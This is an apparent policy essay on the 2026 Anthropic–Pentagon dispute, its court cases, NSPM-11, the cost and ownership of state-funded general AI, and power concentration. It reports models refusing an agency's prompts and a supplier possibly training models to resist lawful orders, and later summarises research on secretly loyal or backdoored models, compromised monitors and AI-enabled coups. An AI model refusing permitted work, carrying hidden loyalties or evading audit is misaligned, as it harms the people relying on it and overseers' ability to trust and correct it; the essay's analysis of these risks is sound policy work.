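The Pentagon argues that a lab that disapproved of a use could train its model to be reluctant, and that testers might miss it. Anthropic decides how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon will always want the next version. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered unwanted refusals in 2025,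 when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Lin saw no sign of malice.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic claimed a supplier's right to choose what it sells, not a right to run military operations. In his public refusal, Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

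The company had a different reason for each limit. It objected to autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet operate them reliably, and its makers knew how it failed. That objection would no longer apply if the model became good enough. The company objected to surveillance mainly on legal grounds, arguing that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency may be够allowed to look at many scattered records about a person, partly because nobody had the time to combine them all. A general model could combine them quickly. If that is why the law allows it, "all lawful uses" gives the least protection where the law is most out of date. The Pentagon's own lawyers would also usually decide what was lawful, often in secret.

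The accountability argument works well against a supplier that wants a say in particular missions, but less well against one that rules out two uses in advance and lets the customer go elsewhere. Congress can write such limits into law, as Slotkin's bill would, and its failure to do so yet does not show that it approves of mass surveillance.

Hidden training is a real worry, but the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept all lawful uses would not remove it, because a lab that accepts such a term can shape its next model as secretly as one that refuses. The government came close to admitting this when it argued in Lin's court that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude's behavior whatever the contract said. Lin took that argument as a concession that signing would not have protected Anthropic.

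### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The agreement allowed use for "all lawful purposes", which was in effect the term Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic's limits would have prohibited some lawful uses, while OpenAI's mostly require the Pentagon to follow rules it already had, even with the surveillance ban announced in March.

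OpenAI's filters and cleared staff give it some means of enforcing its restrictions, which Anthropic lacked, although Anthropic's restrictions were stricter. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on a very bad day, and outsiders cannot test the filters to check his claim. If the filters ever blocked a lawful operation, the Pentagon would have the same complaint against OpenAI that it made against Anthropic, with a better factual basis.

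### Two labels and two courts

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two separate laws. Congress requires challenges under the newer law to be filed in a particular appeals court, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | Label under section 3252 | Label under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military purchasing provision from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
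| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system | "Manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Latest position | Set aside | In force, with a request for rehearing pending in November |

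In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. The memo warned of back doors, but Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that a deployed copy of Claude does not change and that the company cannot enter, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon also tests each new version before installing it. The government then cited a lack of trust instead. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, so her ruling protects a lab from punishment for refusing the Pentagon but doesn't entitle it to a contract.

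Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings had already narrowed in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, on the website of the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department said military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. It said they could also use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The label covered Claude as a component of the Pentagon's systems, but not as a tool contractors used in their own work. An AI ban with an exemption by contract would need to draw a similar line, and Colorado's phrase "in connection with" would draw it very differently.

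The D.C. Circuit read the law in its case more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that a company can pose a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court was not persuaded by the lack of a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude through training and the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

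Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, since it appears in a list with words like "sabotage". She warned that under a broader reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson seems right about the consequences, regardless of who has the better reading of the statute. Every frontier lab's models refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading any lab could arguably be denying a function. The label would then depend on which company the secretary had fallen out with. Anthropic made much the same point in October when it asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

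When Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the law in Washington lets the Pentagon exclude a lab because of the limits the lab puts on its own product.

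### Replacing Claude

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second label while the case continued, so the Pentagon could apply it before the judges ruled. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military AI supplies during a war.

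In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that he expected to finish that month, as Vincent reports. Michael, who was not a neutral judge, added that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of which company made the model.

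The government replaced a deeply embedded supplier in a little over six months. It could do this because OpenAI, Google and xAI already had general models of similar quality, which they had built largely for civilian customers. A ban would remove those substitutes, unless several labs were training exempt models at the same time.

Anthropic continued to build general AI. In April it announced Mythos, a model it first offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed senior officials on it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while another was removing one.

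Anthropic lost business because of the dispute. More than 100 corporate customers told the company they were worried about the measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says it has already lost billions. The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little, since its revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked the broadest measures by then. Anthropic's survival therefore shows that a lab can do without most of its military work, but not that it could survive a boycott by every company that sells to the military.

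### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national-security agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly and to buy from several suppliers. They must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

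Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can end a contract for default, which means the company is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors, so it would apply to a lab whose models an agency uses through Palantir's platform. An agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year and must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

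A single refusal to sign a contract is probably not a repeated pattern. But the agencies decide what counts as one, and the memorandum gives companies no right to sue under it. *Harden It or Ship It?*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Ward & Berry, contrasts the memorandum with an executive order that Trump signed three days earlier. The order set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, while the memorandum puts pressure on the same companies through their contracts.

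The memorandum's rule against disabling systems unexpectedly fits Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's. Anthropic could not switch off its classified copies of Claude, whereas OpenAI's control of its filters looks much more like the capability the memorandum is meant to eliminate. A promise in the contract might satisfy the rule, but the surest method is for the government to hold the weights and run the model itself. The government would then have firm control over use, and the lab could keep its own copy.

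The memorandum also affects limits that rest on existing rules. It ordered the Pentagon to update its main directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. If the new version is looser, a lab that agreed only to follow the directive could have a looser limit too, unless its contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and embedded ideological bias, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil-liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

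Today a lab that loses its federal contracts loses revenue. If training general AI were banned except under a government contract, an agency head could use the termination clause to close down a lab's whole general AI programme, or let the programme continue under a waiver that lasts only one year.

### Two models and an export order

Besides contracts, the government can use export controls to pressure a lab. In the early summer of 2026, it pressed Anthropic for nearly three weeks to disable access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability* (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026) describes a directive about access by foreign nationals, which the government enforced with export controls. Anthropic switched off access, and the Commerce Department later lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to fairly general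 use, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved cybersecurity work.

In March the Pentagon called Anthropic a danger because it might switch off its model, but by July another department had made the company switch off two models. These positions are consistent if the principle is that only the state may decide when a model is available. They are harder to reconcile with the June executive order, because a company that must withdraw a model until the Commerce Department allows it back is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, even if only for three weeks.

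The episode divided Trump's allies. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, warned that slowing releases would give ground to China, while others thought the caution was justified. Investors complained that nobody knew what rules would govern the next release.

The episode is mildly encouraging about enforcing a ban on general AI, because the government restricted two civilian models quickly and without a new statute. But it acted after Anthropic had trained them, and switching off access did not remove the weights from the company's machines.

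### Refusing the state under a ban

Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. Under a ban, the state might be an exempt lab's only lawful customer for general AI. A lab that refused one clause could lose all of that work, and perhaps the researchers who joined to do it. Most labs would presumably find refusing much harder in that position, so an exemption could leave the state with more obedient suppliers than it has now.

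A ban could instead give labs more leverage over the Pentagon. If only one or two labs could still train a frontier model, the Pentagon could no longer replace a supplier in six months, and the lab could use that to demand limits on use, more money, or the right to keep what it built. Which effect was stronger would depend on how many labs the exemption covered and whether the government could train models itself, which NSPM-11 permits.

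The Anthropic case can't settle this. It involves one company, which was founded around AI safety and says the two limits are part of its purpose, and an administration that attacked it by name. OpenAI faced nearly the same demand that week and signed. Lin's injunction also kept the harshest measures from taking full effect.

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about the use of Anthropic's models, and neither proposed to restrict what the company trained or kept. Trump and Hegseth tried to stop agencies and contractors from dealing with Anthropic, but they did not order it to hand over weights, methods or anything it had learned from military work. Anthropic kept all of these when it left the Pentagon's classified networks and put its effort into the next model, as it was entitled to do. If a ban made general AI lawful only under a government contract, a lab that the Pentagon expelled would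 hold an illegal model from the day its contract ended, so the exemption would need a rule for what happened to that model.

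## Who pays for a general model and who keeps it

If a ban left the state as the only lawful buyer of general AI, a frontier lab would need the state to pay for most of its work. Governments pay for very little of it today. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four labs are worth at most $200 million each, or $25 million a quarter over two years. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.956 billion, so $25 million would have been about 0.15% of it. The Pentagon has recorded about $2 million as committed, which equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue that quarter.

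Anthropic also has other government sales. *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, in The Standard, quotes court filings in which the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public bodies in 2026, including over $150 million tied to the Defense Department. The company also projected that its public-sector business would reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. Anthropic gave these figures to show a judge how much it stood to lose, so it had no reason to understate them. Even so, $500 million is less than 1% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

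Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the possible loss from the Pentagon's blacklisting much higher, at tens of billions of dollars over the coming years. But their estimate included indirect contracts, presumably sales to companies that work for the government. A ban on civil sales would end many of those sales too, unless the exemption covered contractors' own office work.

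Investors do not seem to have treated the Pentagon as an essential customer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was valued at $380 billion when Hegseth threatened it in February. By November it was seeking a reported valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in its stock-market listing, although one of the Pentagon's two supply-chain labels was still in force.

### What a state-only market would cost

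Computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts it at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure made up more than half of the company's $34.5 billion in expenses over nine months. They must therefore have cost at least $8.3 billion in the third quarter, or $33 billion a year at that rate.

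A lab without civil customers would not need all of this computing, because much of it goes into answering customers' requests. If training and research take a quarter of the total, which is only a guess, the state would have to pay about $8 billion a year for one lab's computing, before salaries. That is some 80 times what the $200 million ceiling provides in a year. If the share is half, the bill would be nearly $17 billion.

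The Pentagon's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year included $13.4 billion for autonomy, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Funding one lab at $8 billion a year would have used more than half of that request. Intelligence agencies publish their total budget, recently a little over $100 billion a year, but keep their AI spending secret.

The United States could still afford it. The defense budget is close to $1 trillion a year, so one lab's computing would take less than 1%. But Congress would have to fund the lab like a major weapons program, and it usually votes money one year at a time, while Anthropic's computing deals last up to 20 years. If the government wanted to be able to replace a supplier, as the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, it would also have to keep at least two or three labs in business. Computing for three labs would cost about $25 billion a year on the same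 assumption.

These estimates could soon be too low. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter was almost five times what it had been a year earlier, according to MarketWatch. Another year of such growth would turn $8 billion into $40 billion. But a ban would leave many chips idle, which should make computing cheaper. Labs would also no longer be competing for civil customers, though they might still be racing China.

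The labs would also have large financial obligations when a ban began. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027. Some of the contracts require payment even if the company leaves the computers idle, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $213.8 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met. A court might excuse a company from a contract that had become illegal to perform, but renting computers would still be legal under a tools-only law.

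*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover about two years of payments at the coming year's rate. Anthropic could rent spare capacity to companies that build narrow tools, though probably at a loss. Labs in this position would press for the widest exemption they could get, and an agency that depended on their models would have good reason to support them.

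### Palantir's government revenue

Palantir shows that an AI company can do well from government work if it does not have to train frontier models. Commercial customers supplied $1.168 billion of its $2.313 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), and governments supplied the other half, about $1.145 billion. Within the United States, commercial customers paid more than the government for the first time (Dina, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, 2026).

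Palantir's worldwide government revenue for the quarter would have paid for less than two weeks of Anthropic's computing. Palantir can operate on that revenue because other companies pay to train the models it installs. If a ban ended the labs' civil sales, somebody would have to pay for that training, and Palantir could not do it alone. Its government revenue is about $4.6 billion a year at the current rate, roughly half the low estimate of the training cost for a single lab.

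An integrator could pass some of the cost on to its agency customers, so the Pentagon might fund a general model through its Palantir bill without signing a contract with the lab.

### Who owns the work

The government does not normally own a model it pays for. When the Pentagon buys commercial software, it generally gets the same licence as other customers. Under the standard purchasing rules, its rights to software that a contractor develops specially for the military depend on who paid for the development.

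| Who paid | What the government may usually do |
|---|---|
| The company | Use the software, with tight limits on copying and sharing |
| The company and the government | Use it, and let others use it, for government purposes; after five years, normally for any purpose |
| The government | Use it and share it for any purpose |

The middle row describes "government purpose rights", which let the Pentagon give the software to a rival contractor for military work but not for its commercial products. In all three cases, the original company normally keeps ownership and may sell the software to others. The rules are meant to protect the government's access to what it paid for, not to keep a contractor out of the civil market, so a ban that relied on them to prevent a return to civil use would fail.

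The rules on who keeps a government-funded model could even help a forbidden one spread. If the government paid for all of the development, it could lawfully give the model to any company, unless the ban also restricted the agency. If it paid for only part, it could normally do the same after five years.

It can also be hard to establish who paid, since the labs' prototype agreements are exempt from the usual cost accounting. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) reports that Congress's defense policy bill of December 2025 would also exempt "nontraditional" contractors, a category that includes many technology firms, from certifying their cost data. Without that data, the Pentagon will struggle to prove that it helped pay for a model.

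The rules also date from long before anyone sold model weights. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide for its contracting officers on intellectual property in AI programs. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, counts nine references to retraining in the guide's 15 pages. Under the guide, weights are "model data", which determines whether the Pentagon can maintain a model, retrain it and change its behavior. But the guide does not specify whether the lab will do the retraining, the Pentagon will do it alone, or the Pentagon will hire one of the lab's competitors.

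The Pentagon wants these rights because it has had trouble maintaining equipment without them. In 2006 Congress's auditors found that the military lacked the technical data it needed to maintain several aircraft, including the C-17 transport. The Air Force wanted to develop its own ability to maintain the C-17, but some suppliers refused to provide the data. A lab that keeps its model as a "black box" puts the Pentagon in a similar position. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported during the Anthropic dispute that experts thought the labs might come to see losing control of their innovations as a condition of military work.

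Fine-tuned models are harder to divide between a lab and an agency. If a lab fine-tunes its commercial model on an agency's secret reports, the new weights combine the lab's original training with what the model learned from the reports, and neither side can extract its part. Some fine-tuning methods avoid this by storing the changes in a small separate file. The agency could own that file and delete it when the contract ended, but the file is useless without the lab's original model.

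Contracts also need to cover the data a system produces in use. A lab can use records of prompts, answers and errors to find where its model fails, even if it never trains on a secret document. The 2025 defense bill required intelligence agencies to write template contract terms on data rights but, as Toh points out, did not require agencies to use them. "Other transaction" agreements, the type the four labs signed, need not include the standard clauses.

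An agency depends less on the lab that built its model if it retrains the model without that lab or moves it to another contractor. But each contractor that receives the weights is another private company with a forbidden model. An exemption should let the agency choose who maintains the model, and require the work to be done on machines the agency controls.

### How exempt work could return to civil use

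Consider a lab that trains a general model for an intelligence agency under an exemption, while the law limits its civil business to narrow tools. It could use the model for civil profit in four steps:

1. The lab delivers the weights and keeps a copy, perhaps to fix faults.
2. Its engineers have the copy answer millions of questions about suspicious bank transactions.
3. They train a small model on those answers, a technique called distillation.
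4. The lab sells the small model to banks as a fraud detector.

A ban on selling the general model would not stop this, so the contract would have to forbid the lab from using the model or its output outside the agency's work. Since deletion is hard to verify, the lab should also train the model on the agency's machines and keep the weights there. An inspector could then check those machines' logs and, if the lab's next fraud detector were suspiciously good, ask to see its training data.

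Methods are harder to contain. A researcher on the agency's project might find an order of training examples that produces the same ability with half the computing. The lab could then add the method to its shared code, and its civilian teams could use it in their next narrow model. If Congress later lifts the ban, the lab can use the method to train a general model more cheaply than its competitors can.

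To stop this, the contract could list the methods the lab already had and give the agency control of any new ones, so that the lab would need permission to use them elsewhere. The lab would still be tempted to claim that it had an idea first, so somebody would have to make the list before the work started and keep the project's code separate. A rule that covered every small improvement would be unworkable, so the agency might do better to restrict only methods that make general training much cheaper.

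A general model can also find new methods by itself. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A lab with such a model would gain more from a month of internal research with it than from selling it to a few banks, so the term on internal use is probably the most important one in the contract.

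Staff take their skills with them when they change jobs. A contract could require separate teams for exempt and civil work, and a paid waiting period before anyone moved between them. Those terms can work inside one lab, but several of the leading labs are based in California, which generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A federal statute could override that for the few people with the most sensitive knowledge. A waiting period of a year or two might be enough in a field that changes this fast, though it wouldn't help with skills that stay useful for longer.

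Computing sites return to civil use most easily because they can train narrow models as well as general ones. Labs rent much of their computing from other companies. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, as Forlini reports. Google and SpaceX also train their own general models, so if an agency paid a lab for an exempt training run, some of the money could pay for chips that a competing lab owned and could keep after the contract ended.

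The simplest remedy is for the government to own the site and the chips, as it owned the nuclear weapons plants that contractors ran. If it rents them instead, the contract could give the government first claim on the machines when the work ends and require the owner to record any later training run above a set size. Some subsidy would still reach civilian business. That is tolerable if the owner uses the site for lawful tools, which an inspector can check.

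### The case for commercial reuse

Companies would object that these terms would destroy the arrangement that makes state AI cheap and up to date. The figures support this objection. Civil customers have paid almost the entire cost of Claude, and the Pentagon got access for a tiny share of it. Those customers also push labs to release new versions quickly and charge less for them. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, three times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

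A model that only one agency uses could easily fall years behind, as other specialised military software has. Companies might also refuse the work. Trope expects many AI developers to decline to bid rather than let the Pentagon retrain their models as it likes. A contract that also took their new methods and delayed their engineers' next jobs would be much less attractive.

Military research has also often benefited civilians. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, complained in 2019 that Silicon Valley had forgotten how much it owed to military research in the 1950s and 1960s. A rule that kept everything invented under contract from civilian use would have held back much of ordinary electronics.

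This argument for commercial reuse is strong under today's laws, which let a lab sell general AI to anyone, but weaker under a ban, which would forbid selling it to civil customers. Legislators who wanted both the ban and a military exemption would have to accept that the Pentagon could no longer share the cost of general AI with banks and software companies. If they let the labs recover that cost through civil use of the exempt work, the exemption would meet both conditions for a loophole.

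They could still allow some reuse. Methods for testing models, protecting weights from theft and making narrow tools more reliable would be useful outside government, and a contract could allow their release after an inspector had checked that they did not make general training easier. The state would have to pay for the rest. Because each lab would cost $8 billion or more a year, Congress might reasonably ask whether the agency needed a new general model or could use narrow tools for most of its work.

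## Arguments about power when companies build for an exempt state

A ban on general AI that exempted the state's suppliers would affect who holds power as well as who earns money. The case against such an exemption has four steps:

1. A few companies would be the only lawful builders of general AI, so the state would depend on them.
2. The state would be their only lawful customer, so they would depend on the state.
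3. Secrecy would stop outsiders from checking either side.
4. A small group of officials or executives could therefore use general AI to take power that nobody had given them.

The steps come from several writers, most of whom were considering a race to build general AI, not a ban on it. A lab and an agency that need each other can both gain power over everyone else, even if their dependence limits the power each has over the other.

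*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI more capable than humans could let a handful of people seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs the help of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, and any of them can refuse, but AI could do their work. A head of government could replace officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of a lab could build systems that are secretly loyal to him or her. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design.

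This is a forecast. Nobody has carried out such a coup or knows how capable the AI would have to be. The earlier steps are easier to test, because governments already buy AI from a small number of companies.

### A few lawful builders

The American defense industry has been through something similar. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, invited about two dozen defense executives to dinner at the Pentagon and told them to prepare for catastrophic cuts in military spending. Within a couple of decades the industry had shrunk from dozens of firms to five big ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A ban on civil sales would cut the frontier labs' revenue much more deeply, because only a small part of it comes from governments.

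In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson offer a rule of thumb for how many labs could survive. If general AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Under a ban with an exemption, Congress would set the revenue, so the number of labs would be a political decision, and funding one would be cheaper than funding three.

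Besides having more bargaining power, a lab with few rivals could expect the government to rescue it if it ran out of money. *Soft nationalization*, a 2024 forecast of how the US government would come to control AI, notes that Washington has taken over or bailed out very large companies to protect the economy, but gives this motive less weight for AI. The government would find it hard to let a lab fail if that lab was one of two lawful builders and owed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing.

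Having few suppliers does not by itself make a coup likely. The five big defense firms have a great deal of influence over budgets, and none of them has tried to overthrow the government. But unlike a fighter jet, a sufficiently capable general model might be able to plan its own use. Davidson and his co-authors therefore worry more about exclusive access than about the number of firms.

Competition for civil customers now limits exclusive access, because a lab that held back its best model for long would lose business to a rival. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which stayed limited to approved cybersecurity work, is one of the existing exceptions. Under a ban, access to every general model would be restricted.

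*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the best Chinese open-weight models three to six months behind the leading closed ones. An American exemption would therefore give the Pentagon little advantage over people abroad, who could still download those models. But if the ban covered possession, law-abiding Americans could not download them, and a government planning a coup would care much more about its own citizens' AI than about foreigners'.

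### One lawful customer

A monopsony is a market with a single buyer, and Lockheed Martin comes close to working in one. Dubach reports in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* that the company earns 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts, and that the F-35 fighter alone brings in 26% of its $71 billion in annual sales. Lockheed took about 50 years to become this dependent on the government, and Dubach expects AI labs to get there faster. Under a ban that exempted the state, they would become this dependent as soon as the law took effect.

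The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic is good evidence that a government will use this kind of leverage even against a company with many other customers.

When one buyer faces one seller, bargaining power depends largely on which of them can wait longer. An agency that holds a model's weights can keep using the model during a dispute, while the lab must keep paying for its computers. But Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that frontier models lose their value within months as newer ones appear. The state would probably have more leverage at first, and the lab would gain leverage as the old model aged, especially if China kept producing better ones.

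The government might also become a part-owner of the AI companies it buys from. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that Trump said on 5 June that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Three days earlier, Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI firms as a one-time tax and place it in a public fund with votes and board seats. David Sacks warned that nationalizing AI would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward".

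Sacks's warning applies especially well to exempt suppliers, because the government would be their customer, regulator and shareholder at once. If part of a lab's profits went to the Treasury, officials would also have a reason to tolerate some return to civil use. Unlike stakes handed straight to the administration, Sanders's fund might avoid the worst of this if its directors were independent of the president and of the agencies that buy AI.

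Schneier on Security suggests going further if the labs fail in the markets, by turning them into national laboratories under democratic control. No private owner would then profit from an exemption, and no chief executive would have a private chain of command. But the state would have more power, so the result would depend on how real the democratic control was. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. That caution applies here, because a government can control a lab's weights without owning its shares, or own the shares and leave the weights where they are.

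### Loyalties hidden in a model

A model has a secret loyalty if it advances the interests of a particular person or organisation without its operators, auditors or users being told. This is roughly the definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The beneficiary might be a foreign state, a company executive or a government official.

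Researchers have shown that the simplest forms of secret loyalty are possible. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, describes small models that Lamerton and Roger trained to favour a chosen beneficiary under narrow conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly about their loyalties never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, so that others could test their auditing methods. Nobody has yet demonstrated a model that can decide for itself how best to serve a secret beneficiary across many situations, though a coup would probably need something closer to that.

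In a related case, outsiders found in July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended, which is plausible. Consulting an owner's opinions is also much less serious than a plot, but Pentagon staff now use a version of Grok.

Outsiders could catch Grok 4's odd behavior because anyone could use the model. If a lab trained a model under an exemption for use on one agency's classified network, there would be no public users to notice such behavior. Contracting would also create more opportunities to tamper with the model, since the integrator and the agency can both change how it behaves.

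The danger could also come from the customer. An official might order a model that obeyed that official personally, ahead of the law or the office, and a lab with no other customers would find it hard to refuse. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic was instead that a supplier might secretly train its model to resist lawful orders. Both are possible, so a test that only the supplier or only the customer controls is not enough.

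The Pentagon's tests before installation are less effective against a loyalty that a model shows only in rare conditions than against ordinary faults. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, but that offers little reassurance because a loyalty would normally get into the weights before delivery.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* also warns that someone with access to a lab's training process could compromise the software that monitors the model. OpenAI's classified agreement relies on filters and monitoring tools that OpenAI itself supplies. The agenda advises governments to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the model's maker and to buy models from several companies. It also recommends that labs restrict access to the training process, even for their own executives.

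*AI-Enabled Coups* gives much the same advice and adds to it. The paper recommends that labs enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several independent groups. It recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the labs more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from multiple providers.

The Pentagon already uses models from several labs, and Trump's June memorandum tells national-security agencies to buy from more than one. But the number of contracts can overstate the protection this gives. If two integrators build on the same lab's model, both systems inherit any hidden loyalty in it, so together they offer only one chance to catch it. An exemption could require at least two models that different labs trained separately.

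A ban would make frontier systems harder to share, because most of the people who might examine a model could not lawfully have it. Congress, the courts' technical experts and an independent inspector could still get access if the exemption named them.

### What secrecy hides

The claim about secrecy is the best supported of the four steps. The evidence includes the blacked-out oversight terms in OpenAI's agreement and the crimes at Rocky Flats that the Energy Department did little to look for.

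Secrecy also changes what employees can do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", that protecting general AI from Chinese spies will require extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom for researchers to leave. He is probably right about the spies, but the same measures would make it very difficult for an engineer who had found a hidden loyalty to tell anybody.

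A government can give up some secrecy without losing much security. An adversary learns little from knowing that an agency has ordered a general model, or who inspected it. Legislators could require agencies to publish those facts and to tell a committee of Congress how much computing was used. Aschenbrenner himself wants more openness than the Manhattan Project allowed. He points out that even the vice president did not know about the atomic bomb, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of any AI project.

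### Aschenbrenner's government project

In his June 2024 chapter, Aschenbrenner forecast that some form of US government general AI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, and possibly as early as late 2026. He thought the labs might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed do, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies, and he did not expect researchers to become government employees. He expected the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

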